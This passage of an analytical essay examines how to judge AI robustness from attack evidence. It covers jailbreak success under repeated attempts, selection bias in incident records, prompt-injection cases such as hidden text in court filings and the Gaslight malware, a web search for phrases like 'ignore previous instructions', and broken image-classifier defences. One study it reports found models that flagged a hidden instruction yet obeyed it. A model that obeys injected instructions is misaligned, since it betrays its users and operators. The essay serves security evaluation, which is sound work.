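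*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives how failure rates fall with repeated attempts and checks the result on jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each new attempt. The share of requests still unbroken usually shrinks much more slowly, following a power law of roughly *k*⁻ᵇ after *k* attempts, where *b* is a constant. The paper proves that this happens when the distribution of success rates across requests also follows a power law near zero. The share fell faster for one model, Llama 3 8B, because every request got through within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

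Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea for forecasting. They assumed that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that get through is then approximately

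$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The fraction with Γ is a constant, and *α* sets the speed. If *α* is 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests to a tenth.

One study tested three attacks on two models. From 100 attempts per request, its best method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12 points. If all 100 attempts on a request had failed, the simpler method set that request's success rate to zero and so predicted that every later attempt would fail too. Against GPT-4.1 mini, for example, it predicted that an attack making random changes to letters would succeed on 77% of requests, when the true figure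 was 93%.

In the same experiments, which attack worked better depended on the number of attempts. On the first attempt, random letter changes did worse against GPT-4.1 mini than prompts from a model trained to write attacks. By the 15th attempt the random changes did better, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. A crude method that fails once may therefore be a serious threat if the attacker can easily repeat it. The likelihood ratio must use the chance that a weak system would withstand as many attempts as the attacker actually made.

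*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, requests with extremely low success rates are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts. A forecast that kept the early exponent would eventually be too optimistic about the defense. The model was fitted to at most 100 variations of each request but predicted the results for 10,000. However, Biroli tested only fairly small open language models, and in most experiments he added noise to the language model's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker could not do. The structure of his model also held when he changed characters in the request instead.

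The disagreement between the models matters much less for judging what one failure shows than for making long forecasts, because the chance of success rises with repeated attempts under either model. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values may change with a different set of requests. Both models treat attempts as independent draws, so neither covers adaptive attacks.

### Attacks of a kind nobody has seen

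Even a perfect forecast for known attacks would leave out new ones. Statisticians have a simple way of estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{new kind})=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If an archive of 100 attacks contains 60 copies of one message, 30 of another and ten messages that each appear once, the estimate is 10/100, or 10%.

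This works because we can remove each observation in turn, treat it as if it were new, and check whether its kind appears among the rest. Its kind will be missing only if that observation was the sole example, so the share of such observations is a reasonable estimate of how often a new observation will be of a kind not seen before.

After one attack of one kind, *N*₁ and *n* are both 1, so the estimated chance that the next attack will be of a new kind is 1. One attack can't justify that certainty. There is no other attack to compare it with, so the estimate would be 1 even if only one kind existed. The average value of *N*₁/*n* equals the average chance of a new kind after *n* − 1 observations. When *n* is 1, that is the chance that the first attack is of a new kind, which is always 1. With two observations the estimate is still crude, since it is 1 if they differ in kind and 0 if they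 match.

A larger sample helps only if it resembles random draws from a stable source. Someone who had seen only FRUITSHELL and the nine scripts that copied its comment would have counted one kind ten times and estimated the chance of a new kind at zero. Other attackers later used false error messages and forbidden text. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind, since sorting messages by exact wording will usually produce more unique examples than sorting them by technique. A count of past attacks also can't capture the incentive to invent something new once defenders block the old messages.

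So the estimate of 1 should not be taken literally, but it is a useful reminder that one attack gives no information about how varied attacks are.

### Whether observation can show that a system is secure

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues more generally that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show it is secure, because security includes what will happen in the future and a bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley's example is his own six-letter, all-lowercase password at a large online shop, which he had used for 15 years without incident. If we treat each year as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of trouble is still about 18%.

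He distinguishes systems to which nothing bad will happen from those to which nothing bad can happen. This is close to the difference between low current risk and robustness. If nothing bad can happen to a system, then nothing bad will, but a password someone could guess may be safe in practice only because nobody tries. Observation can't confirm that a system meets either condition.

Proof does not fully solve the problem, since any proof about security relies on assumptions about the attacker. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee against every alteration within a stated limit, so it protects only against attackers who stay within that limit.

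Herley mainly criticizes the claim that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require showing that a system without the measure is secure, which nobody can do. Security advice therefore accumulates, because new attacks can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. But one successful attack can refute a claim that a defence is sufficient, such as the claim that an AI system is robust.

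An obvious reply is that certainty is too high a standard. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* compares the problem to the example of swans, in which no number of white ones proves that all swans are white. Yet people rely on generalisations like this all the time. A failed attack can also raise the probability that a system is robust, from 50% to 91% in the calculation with the strong attack.

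The reply is correct, and Herley would probably accept much of it. He writes that probabilistic approaches are very useful in practice when they assume realistic limits on what attackers can do, know and spend. But the 91% came from a calculation with only two possibilities, in which any weak system was weak against the observed attack. A system might stop this attack as well as a robust one does and still be weak against another.

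Suppose the observer adds that third possibility and gives each of the three a one-third chance: the system is robust, it is weak against this attack, or it is weak only against a different attack. After the strong attack fails, the probability that the system is weak against it falls to about 5%, while the probabilities of robustness and of a weakness elsewhere each rise to about 48%. If the same attack keeps failing, the probability of robustness approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because the attack is equally likely to fail against a robust system and one with a different weakness (a likelihood ratio of 1).

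This is a probabilistic version of Herley's asymmetry. One success could reduce the probability that a system is robust almost to zero, while repeated failures of a single attack can raise it only to a limit that depends on how plausible other weaknesses were at the start. To raise the probability further, a tester has to use different attacks, preferably ones that would work against systems with those other weaknesses.

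In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley advised people to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong. The developer of an AI malware analyst, for example, might predict that fewer than 5% of a named set of messages will produce a false clean verdict within 100 attempts each. An outside tester could disprove that prediction in an afternoon, whereas the claim "our analyst resists prompt injection" doesn't specify which attacks count or how many successes would refute it.

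## Which attacks are noticed and reported

The formulas for runs of failures apply only if the record would include any success. Records of real attacks often don't meet this condition. The public hears of an attack only after someone has noticed it, recognised it as an attack, investigated it and published the result, and successes and failures may drop out at different rates along the way. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

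### From attempt to publication

One attack from the summer of 2026 went through every stage. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a man representing himself in a Connecticut court who hid instructions in a filing, in tiny white type, for any AI model that read it to agree with him. Someone working for the court noticed that the document had more white space than his others. The court looked closer, found the hidden text and described it in a public filing. A lawyer who studies AI came across the case and posted about it, and the press then covered it.

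The judge noted that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the attack's failure is not evidence about any model's robustness. Odd spacing exposed the man's instruction, which might have gone unnoticed in a tidier filing. He told Koebler that he had been auditing the court's systems, and that nobody would ever discover the instruction if the court used no AI.

After a court caught a pro se plaintiff hiding prompt injections in his filings, he hid more text. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the judge's list of it, which includes a line of nonsense, a greeting expressing hope that the reader couldn't see it, and a link to a video. The court probably found these because it knew by then to look for hidden text. Techdirt also mentions lawyers in Brazil whom a labour court caught and fined for the same trick earlier in the year.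 Both attacks failed, but if a hidden instruction had swayed a court's AI summary without anyone noticing, there would have been no case to report.

Failed attacks are more likely than successful ones to be noticed or reported at some stages, and less likely at others. The directions in this table are inferred from how detectors and publishers work, not measured.

| Stage | More likely to pass | Why |
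|---|---|---|
| Attempted | Successes, if the attacker can test in private | He can discard the versions that fail before anyone else sees them |
| Noticed | Usually failures | A blocked input can raise an alert, but a fooled detector raises none. Attacks that cause visible damage are an exception |
| Recognised as an attack | Usually failures | A block comes with a label, but a false "clean" verdict looks like a correct one |
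| Investigated | Usually successes | Harm needs an explanation, but blocked attempts are routine |
| Published | Depends on the publisher | Reporters and researchers prefer successes, but a company has reason to publicise attacks that its product stopped |

### How far the record can be from the truth

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a system and half succeed. The defender notices half of the failures but only 1% of the successes, and publishes everything it notices. The published record will contain 250 failures and 5 successes. The success rate calculated from that record is 5/255, or about 2%, while the true rate is 50%.

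More generally, let *s* be the true success rate, and let *r*ₛ and *r*ғ be the chances that a success and a failure reach the record. Then, on average,

$$\frac{\text{recorded successes}}{\text{recorded failures}}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{r_S}{r_F}$$

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 1 and the last fraction is 0.01/0.5, so the recorded odds are 1 to 50. Small biases at several stages can produce a large overall bias, because the chances of passing each stage multiply. If successes were half as likely as failures to pass each of four stages, they would be one-sixteenth as likely to be recorded.

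A larger record doesn't help. With 10,000 attacks, the record would contain 2,500 failures and 50 successes. The recorded success rate would still be about 2%, and the narrower margin of error would make the wrong answer look more certain. An observer who knew the ratio of *r*ₛ to *r*ғ could correct for it, but estimating that ratio requires some knowledge of the successes that nobody noticed.

In the limiting case, people learn of attacks only when the detector catches them, so *r*ₛ is zero. Every known attack then failed, whether the true success rate is 1% or 99%. A known failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion of the system. The number of catches can still be informative if someone knows the number of attempts. For example, 250 catches would be impressive out of 260 attempts but not out of 1,000.

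Skynet isn't an example of the limiting case, because Check Point Research found the message in the file before testing it on the two models. The file would have come to light whatever the result, and a success against o3 would have been bigger news. SentinelLABS found Gaslight, Mac malware with false system messages, through an update to Apple's built-in malware protection. In both cases the outcome had little influence on whether researchers found the attack.

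### Wald's aircraft

A well-known example of a misleading record is a popular story about Second World War bombers. In the story, the US military planned to add armour where returning planes had the most holes, but the statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back. *The Legend of Abraham Wald* (Casselman) compares the story with the surviving sources and finds "a solid germ of truth" but very little evidence for the best parts.

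Wald's memoranda are highly technical and make no recommendations to the military, although Wald remarks in one that its results could guide where to place armour. Casselman adds in a postscript that W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of Wald's research group, later confirmed part of the story. Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald worked out why this was a mistake. Nothing Casselman cites confirms a dramatic confrontation with the generals.

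*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980, a reprint of memoranda from 1943) gives an example in which 400 planes are sent out, 320 return without a hit, 60 return with one to five hits each, and 20 do not return. The 60 damaged planes took 102 hits in total and still returned, so someone who examined only these planes might conclude that hits were harmless.

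Wald assumed that enemy fire had downed all 20 missing planes and that a plane had the same chance, *q*, of surviving each hit. He then imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane came back. In reality, only a fraction *q*² of the planes hit twice would survive, so if 5% of all planes returned with two hits, the dummy bullets would have hit 0.05/*q*² of them twice. Doing the same for every number of hits must account for all the planes except the 80% that returned untouched:

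$$\frac{0.08}{q}+\frac{0.05}{q^2}+\frac{0.01}{q^3}+\frac{0.005}{q^4}+\frac{0.005}{q^5}=0.20$$

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

Wald applied the method to parts of a plane using another invented data set. The engines made up about 25% of the area exposed to 20-millimetre cannon, but only 7 of the 50 cannon hits on returning planes, or 14%, were on the engines. He calculated that a cannon hit on an engine would destroy the plane 53% of the time.

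The holes in returning planes are like the attacks that a defender knows it has survived. But Wald knew how many planes had set out, so he could count the missing ones, and he had a reasonable estimate of where the hits would fall. When a company's detector lets an attack through, the company usually has no similar count to show that it missed something.

### Records that favour successes

Other records overrepresent successful attacks. A bug bounty pays researchers for attacks that work, so someone whose attack fails usually has nothing to submit. A paper about a new attack is also easier to publish if the attack succeeds. If 5% of attacks succeed and a success is ten times as likely as a failure to be reported, about 34% of the reported attacks will be successes.

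News coverage can cause an attempted attack to be recorded as a successful one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the monitor finds incidents in news articles, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The monitor's AI-generated entry on Gaslight, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, states that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis, and classes the case as an incident that contributed to harm rather than as a potential danger.

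SentinelLABS described only an attempt to mislead such tools and reported no case of one being fooled. Press coverage may account for part of the change. The headline of TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* presents evasion as something the malware can do, but the article says only that a poorly isolated model "could" mistake the messages for real ones. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) similarly says that web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google had mostly found pranks and experiments, and thought the most destructive kind of attack was unlikely to succeed.

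Incident databases record some kinds of incident more than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from media reports. It finds that the database favours surprising or controversial events, draws almost entirely on English-language media, and includes only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover. The number of reports about an incident can also depend on one prolific contributor, who described adding reports until new articles added nothing or time ran out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases give too much weight to large companies in the English-speaking world. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that people who conceal their use of AI at work or in their studies will seldom appear in a database, however common the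 practice is.

Changes in these counts are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The count was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from three entries that each summarised many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

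Mengesha and colleagues treat a database count as a lower bound on harm, because actual harm can't be less than recorded harm. This is reasonable only if someone has checked that each recorded harm happened, and the Gaslight entry is a reason not to assume this.

Companies' own figures have further problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much each company invests in detection, so a rise in reported attacks may mean that the company is catching more of them. Researchers saw the same problem earlier with phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Moore and Clayton (2010), in *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, found that UK banks published the smallest available measure of the money stolen alongside a large and growing number of attacks. Security companies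 published growing counts of malicious web addresses, which made their products look important.

### Skilled attackers and known phrases

The attacker's skill also affects which attacks are recorded. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that most visible activity on criminal forums comes from fairly unsophisticated users of AI, while more capable actors "leave far fewer traces in open forums".

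Its main example is VoidLink, a malicious program for Linux computers that researchers first thought a team had built over several months. A single developer had built it with an AI coding tool, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Check Point Research learned this only because the developer's own security mistakes exposed his planning documents. VoidLink's developer used AI rather than attacking it, but people who write skilled prompt injections may be just as hard to detect. If so, a record made up mostly of crude attacks will make a system look stronger than it is, even if the record includes every crude attack that succeeded.

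Searching the web for hidden instructions avoids some of these biases, because it can find them whether or not they ever worked. Khodayari and his co-authors searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases, mostly variations on familiar wordings such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 31,206 matches, including some from two other services, and after extensive manual checking confirmed 15,387 as instructions to AI systems. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news about prompt injection.

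About 99% of the confirmed instructions were explicit commands to replace the model's task. A search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would be expected to find mostly these, so the figure may reflect the search method rather than how most people write prompt injections. After grouping similar wordings, Khodayari's team found 144 that appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next instruction has a new wording is 144/15,387, or 0.9%. That estimate also covers only instructions that the list of phrases can catch. The team calls its total a lower bound because the search may miss disguised instructions and those in other languages.

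Google also started from known phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. Its archive came from the English-speaking web and left out most social media. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that shared wording across sites suggested organised tools. Their agreement is less reassuring because such searches are most likely to miss sophisticated campaigns.

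Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files that websites provide specifically for AI systems, and reports that a few contain prompt injections. Because the total is known, readers can see that injections are rare in this type of file, which no collection of news stories could show.

Finding an instruction doesn't show whether it works, so Khodayari's team also tested 100 of them on 13 models, asking each model to summarise four versions of the web page. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% with plain text and only 0.2% with the page's complete raw data, which was so long that 25.8% of those runs ended in an error. Part of the apparent resistance was therefore a failure to finish the task. In six runs a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway,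 so a log that counted every detected attack as unsuccessful would have misclassified those runs.

### Correcting the record

The most direct remedy is for the operator to log every input and response, including inputs the detector judged harmless, and have someone review a random sample. In the example with 1,000 attacks, a random tenth of the log would contain about 50 successes and 50 failures, so reviewers who could recognise an attack would easily see that the true success rate was 50%. Logs take up space and may contain private information, but even a modest random sample would be far more useful here than a long list of blocked attacks.

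When someone discovers a new kind of hidden instruction, operators can search old logs for it and find attacks that nobody recognised at the time. Khodayari's team did something similar. They took web pages that contained injections in October 2025 and looked up older copies of them. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that point.

A separate way of discovering attacks also helps. Moore and Clayton learned this from a mistake in their research on how long phishing sites stayed online. They had found that ordinary phishing sites lasted 58 hours on average, which people in the industry thought far too high. They found the explanation when they compared lists from two companies that banks hired to remove such sites. Sites that the responsible company knew about lasted 13 hours on average, while those that only its competitor had found lasted 112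 hours.

Each company quickly removed the sites it found, so its performance looked excellent in its own records. The researchers could see the sites it had missed only because a competitor had found them independently. They recommended that the companies share their lists, but the companies preferred to tell banks that it was valuable to hire all of them.

Two independent lists can also provide an estimate of how many attacks are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest version, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

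$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two lists and *n*₁₂ is the number of attacks on both. Suppose one team finds 100 attacks, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found a quarter of the second team's attacks, so it probably found about a quarter of all attacks, which makes the total about 400. The teams have found 160 different attacks, leaving about 240 unseen.

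The formula breaks down if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017), a study of surveillance on the anonymity network Tor, uses Chapman's version, which avoids this:

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{n_{12}+1}-1$$

With the same lists it gives about 389.

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture–recapture to two lists of phishing sites over 80 days. It estimated that the lists captured about 40% of scams but 80% of the blocks of internet addresses that the scammers used. How complete the lists look therefore depends on what the researcher counts.

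These estimates assume that every attack is equally likely to appear on a list and that appearing on one list doesn't affect its chance of appearing on the other. When entries are copied from one list to another, the lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) found that academic collections of malicious software packages reused detections from industry. Even so, 80% of the packages appeared in only one source.

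Lists that cover different parts of the internet have the opposite problem. Khodayari's team found affected hosts (websites or servers) through Common Crawl, which mostly follows links, and through Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly. The three sources identified 285, 1,700 and 155 hosts, or 2,042 without duplicates, so at most 98 appeared in more than one source. An estimate based on such a small overlap would put the number of undiscovered hosts very high, and probably too high, because the different search methods must explain some of the lack of overlap. Google's search would not provide a good independent list either, because it used the same archive as Khodayari's team and the same kind of phrases.

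The estimate is also less reliable if attackers stop or new ones start between the two counts. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025), a study of how to discover malicious network traffic, warns that estimates over long periods must allow for such changes.

Capture–recapture is also least reliable for outcomes that rarely enter the public record. In the example with 1,000 attacks, the public record contains only 5 of the 500 successes. A random review of a tenth of the log would find about 50 successes, but usually none or one of those 5. Chapman's formula would then give a total of 305 or 152 successes, both far too low. The operator would get a better estimate by ignoring the public record and multiplying the 50 by ten.

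An operator without a full log may have no such alternative, and the overlap between two teams' lists can't be used to estimate how many attacks neither team could have found. If half of all attacks are invisible to both teams, their estimate of 400 may be right for the visible half, but the true total is 800. Skilled attacks that succeed without causing obvious damage are the most likely to be invisible to both teams.

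## How image-classifier defences came to look robust

Researchers who run attacks themselves know about every attempt, so their counts don't depend on anyone noticing and reporting a success. They have done this for years with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "truck" or "frog". Even so, between 2017 and 2020 dozens of published defences turned out to be much weaker than their authors had measured, usually because the authors had attacked them poorly.

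### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier make a mistake. In a photograph, the change is usually too faint to see. A common rule allows the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

A toy classifier shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 image by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, adds the results, and answers "truck" if the total is positive. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.05, or about 4.6. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.08.

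In a real network the best direction for each value depends on the others, so attackers look for it by optimisation. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from the original image and repeats one step many times:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k}L(x_k,y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇*L* shows how a small change in each colour value would affect the penalty *L* when the right answer is *y*. The attacker moves every value by a small amount *α* in the direction that increases the penalty, and "Proj" brings back any value that goes past the limit. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) used 100 such steps to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%.

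Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Researchers can't try every change, so they report the share that survived the attacks they did try. This is an upper bound, because a change they missed might fool the classifier on some of the surviving images. If 60 of 100 images survive, the robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that bound to 20%. If the attacks fail on every image, the bound stays at the classifier's accuracy on unchanged images.

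### The re-evaluations of 2017 to 2020

By 2017 several attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its exact settings, and attackers who knew everything.

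Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. Against a fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One had appeared to work because the pixels around the edge of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are nearly always zero, and existing attacks happened to change them. On colour photographs, that detector found no difference between altered and ordinary images.

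Carlini and Wagner's own first attack on one detector also failed. The detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected any image on which the answers varied too much. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples they designed to evade it. Had they stopped there, they could have reported that it withstood an adaptive attack reasonably well. But they investigated and found that their formula combined quantities of very different sizes, which made the optimisation work poorly. With a new formula, they succeeded 98% of the time. The detector forced them to make larger changes, about five times larger on colour images, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

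*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, some deliberately and some by accident. The study broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the original authors had set for the attacker. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its defence as computationally "impossible". The study carried out an attack of that kind and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

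Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been through such tests. Many of the original "adaptive" tests reused attacks that had beaten earlier defences, without much thought about how the new defences differed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the originals.

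These results are hard to dismiss as the product of choosing easy targets. The 2018 study covered every defence at the conference that was claimed, without proof, to withstand a fully informed attacker, and Tramèr and colleagues chose defences for variety before they knew the outcomes. The original papers are more likely to be a biased sample, because a defence is easier to publish if the attacks in its paper fail. Weak attacks probably helped some of these defences get published.

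### AutoAttack and its limits

One response to so many poor tests was to standardise them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no adjustment by the user. Two of the attacks use projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes and different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one searches at random without gradients. The classifier is counted as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds.

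They ran it on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and the attack in its original paper took far more computation.

The value of combining attacks was clearest on a model that kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0% under another. The two used almost the same gradient-based procedure but maximised different loss functions. Someone who tried only the weaker attack would have seen it fail on almost every image the model normally got right.

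Adversarial training, an older method, held up well. It involves attacking the classifier while it learns and teaching it the right answers for the altered images. The best-known version had a reported robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten categories. *Obfuscated Gradients* could not invalidate that claim, and AutoAttack lowered the figure only to 44%. An attack can therefore fail because the defence is real. The evidence here is good because several strong and quite different attacks gave similar results.

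Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and a defence called k-Winners-Take-All is evidence for this. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the network's scores change abruptly when the image changes very slightly. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of one version from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, which still looks like a modest but real improvement over an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a version with a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image.

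### Why the earlier attacks failed

Pintor and colleagues sorted the causes of failed attacks into six kinds and wrote an automatic check for each. They then took several defences that other researchers had already shown to be weak and repeated the tests of each one on 100 images. The table gives four of their cases.

| Why the attack failed | Defence | Robust accuracy before correction | After correction | Warning sign |
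|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | The gradient is zero or the calculation fails |
| Too few steps | A group of deliberately varied networks | 48% | 0% | The penalty is still changing when the attack ends |
| Wrong objective | A network with an extra "reject" class | 75% | 3% | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes |
| One component ignored | Compressing each image before classification | 74% | 1% | The altered image fools the network alone but not the full system |

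A gradient can vanish simply because the classifier is very confident. For the most common penalty, Croce and Hein give the gradient as

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where *z*ᵢ is the network's score for class *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability it assigns to that class. If *p*ᵧ, the probability of the right answer, is very close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0 and every term almost disappears. The computer may then round the whole gradient to zero.

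Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would have this effect without changing which class scores highest for any image. The classifier would be just as easy to fool, but an attacker who relied on this gradient would not know how to change the image. Something similar happened by accident in one published model. It kept 80% accuracy under an attack that used this penalty, but only 40% under AutoAttack as a whole. Dividing the scores by a constant made the simpler attack much more effective.

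Other defences break the gradient with a step that has sudden jumps. "Thermometer encoding" replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* got around this by running the real defence but calculating the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a claimed accuracy of 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone does better than that, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust, even though it had seemed much more robust.

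The simplest mistake is stopping an attack too early. The original test of the varied networks in the table used ten steps, and 100 were enough to bring the accuracy to zero. Software can also discard a successful attack. Pintor and colleagues found that popular attack programs returned the last image they had produced, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In one of the tests the researchers repeated, this had hidden successful attacks on 33% of the images.

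A wrong objective is harder to spot, because the attack can run without error while optimising for the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues studied one detector that added random noise to each image and checked how much the network's scores changed. Standard attacks produce images that are either barely across the boundary between two classes or classified with unusual confidence, and this test picks up both kinds. The detector's original evaluation included an attack that allowed for the noise, but the network still classified the resulting images with too much confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also allowed for the noise, they fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images, although its claimed detection rate was 71.4%.

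A careful reader can find signs of many of these mistakes. An attacker who can see inside the model can do everything an outsider can, so his attacks should work at least as well. The thermometer paper reported 80% accuracy under direct attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model, which should have been a warning that the direct attack wasn't working properly. AutoAttack's results on k-Winners-Take-All contained a similar clue, because the random search did better than all three gradient-based attacks.

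*Obfuscated Gradients* lists other signs. Many small steps should work better than one large step, and a larger permitted change should lead to more successes. With no limit on the change, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the entire image. Carlini and colleagues add that doubling the number of steps should make no difference to a finished attack, and that if it does, the original attack stopped too soon.

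Passing these checks is only partly reassuring. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the original test of the noise detector, partly because so little was reported beyond the detection rates. Pintor and colleagues say their checks find known kinds of failure and can't rule out a stronger attack. The checks also require many runs under different conditions, and someone who reads about one failed attack on a deployed system has no second run with more steps or a larger change to compare it with.

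### The same mistakes in 2026

Similar problems have since appeared with language-model defences and still occur with image classifiers. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied defences that give every real class its own dummy class. A classifier for ten kinds of object then has twenty possible outputs. Its developers train it to assign ordinary truck pictures to "truck" and attacked truck pictures to "dummy truck". In use, the software converts "dummy truck" back to "truck", so the answer is still right.

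AutoAttack looks for an image on which any other output scores higher than the true class. The dummy class is the easiest one to raise, so the attack tends to end there and do no harm. To fool the classifier, an attacker has to beat both outputs. If there are *K* real classes and the dummy for class *y* is number *y* + *K*, the condition is

$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i>\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})$$

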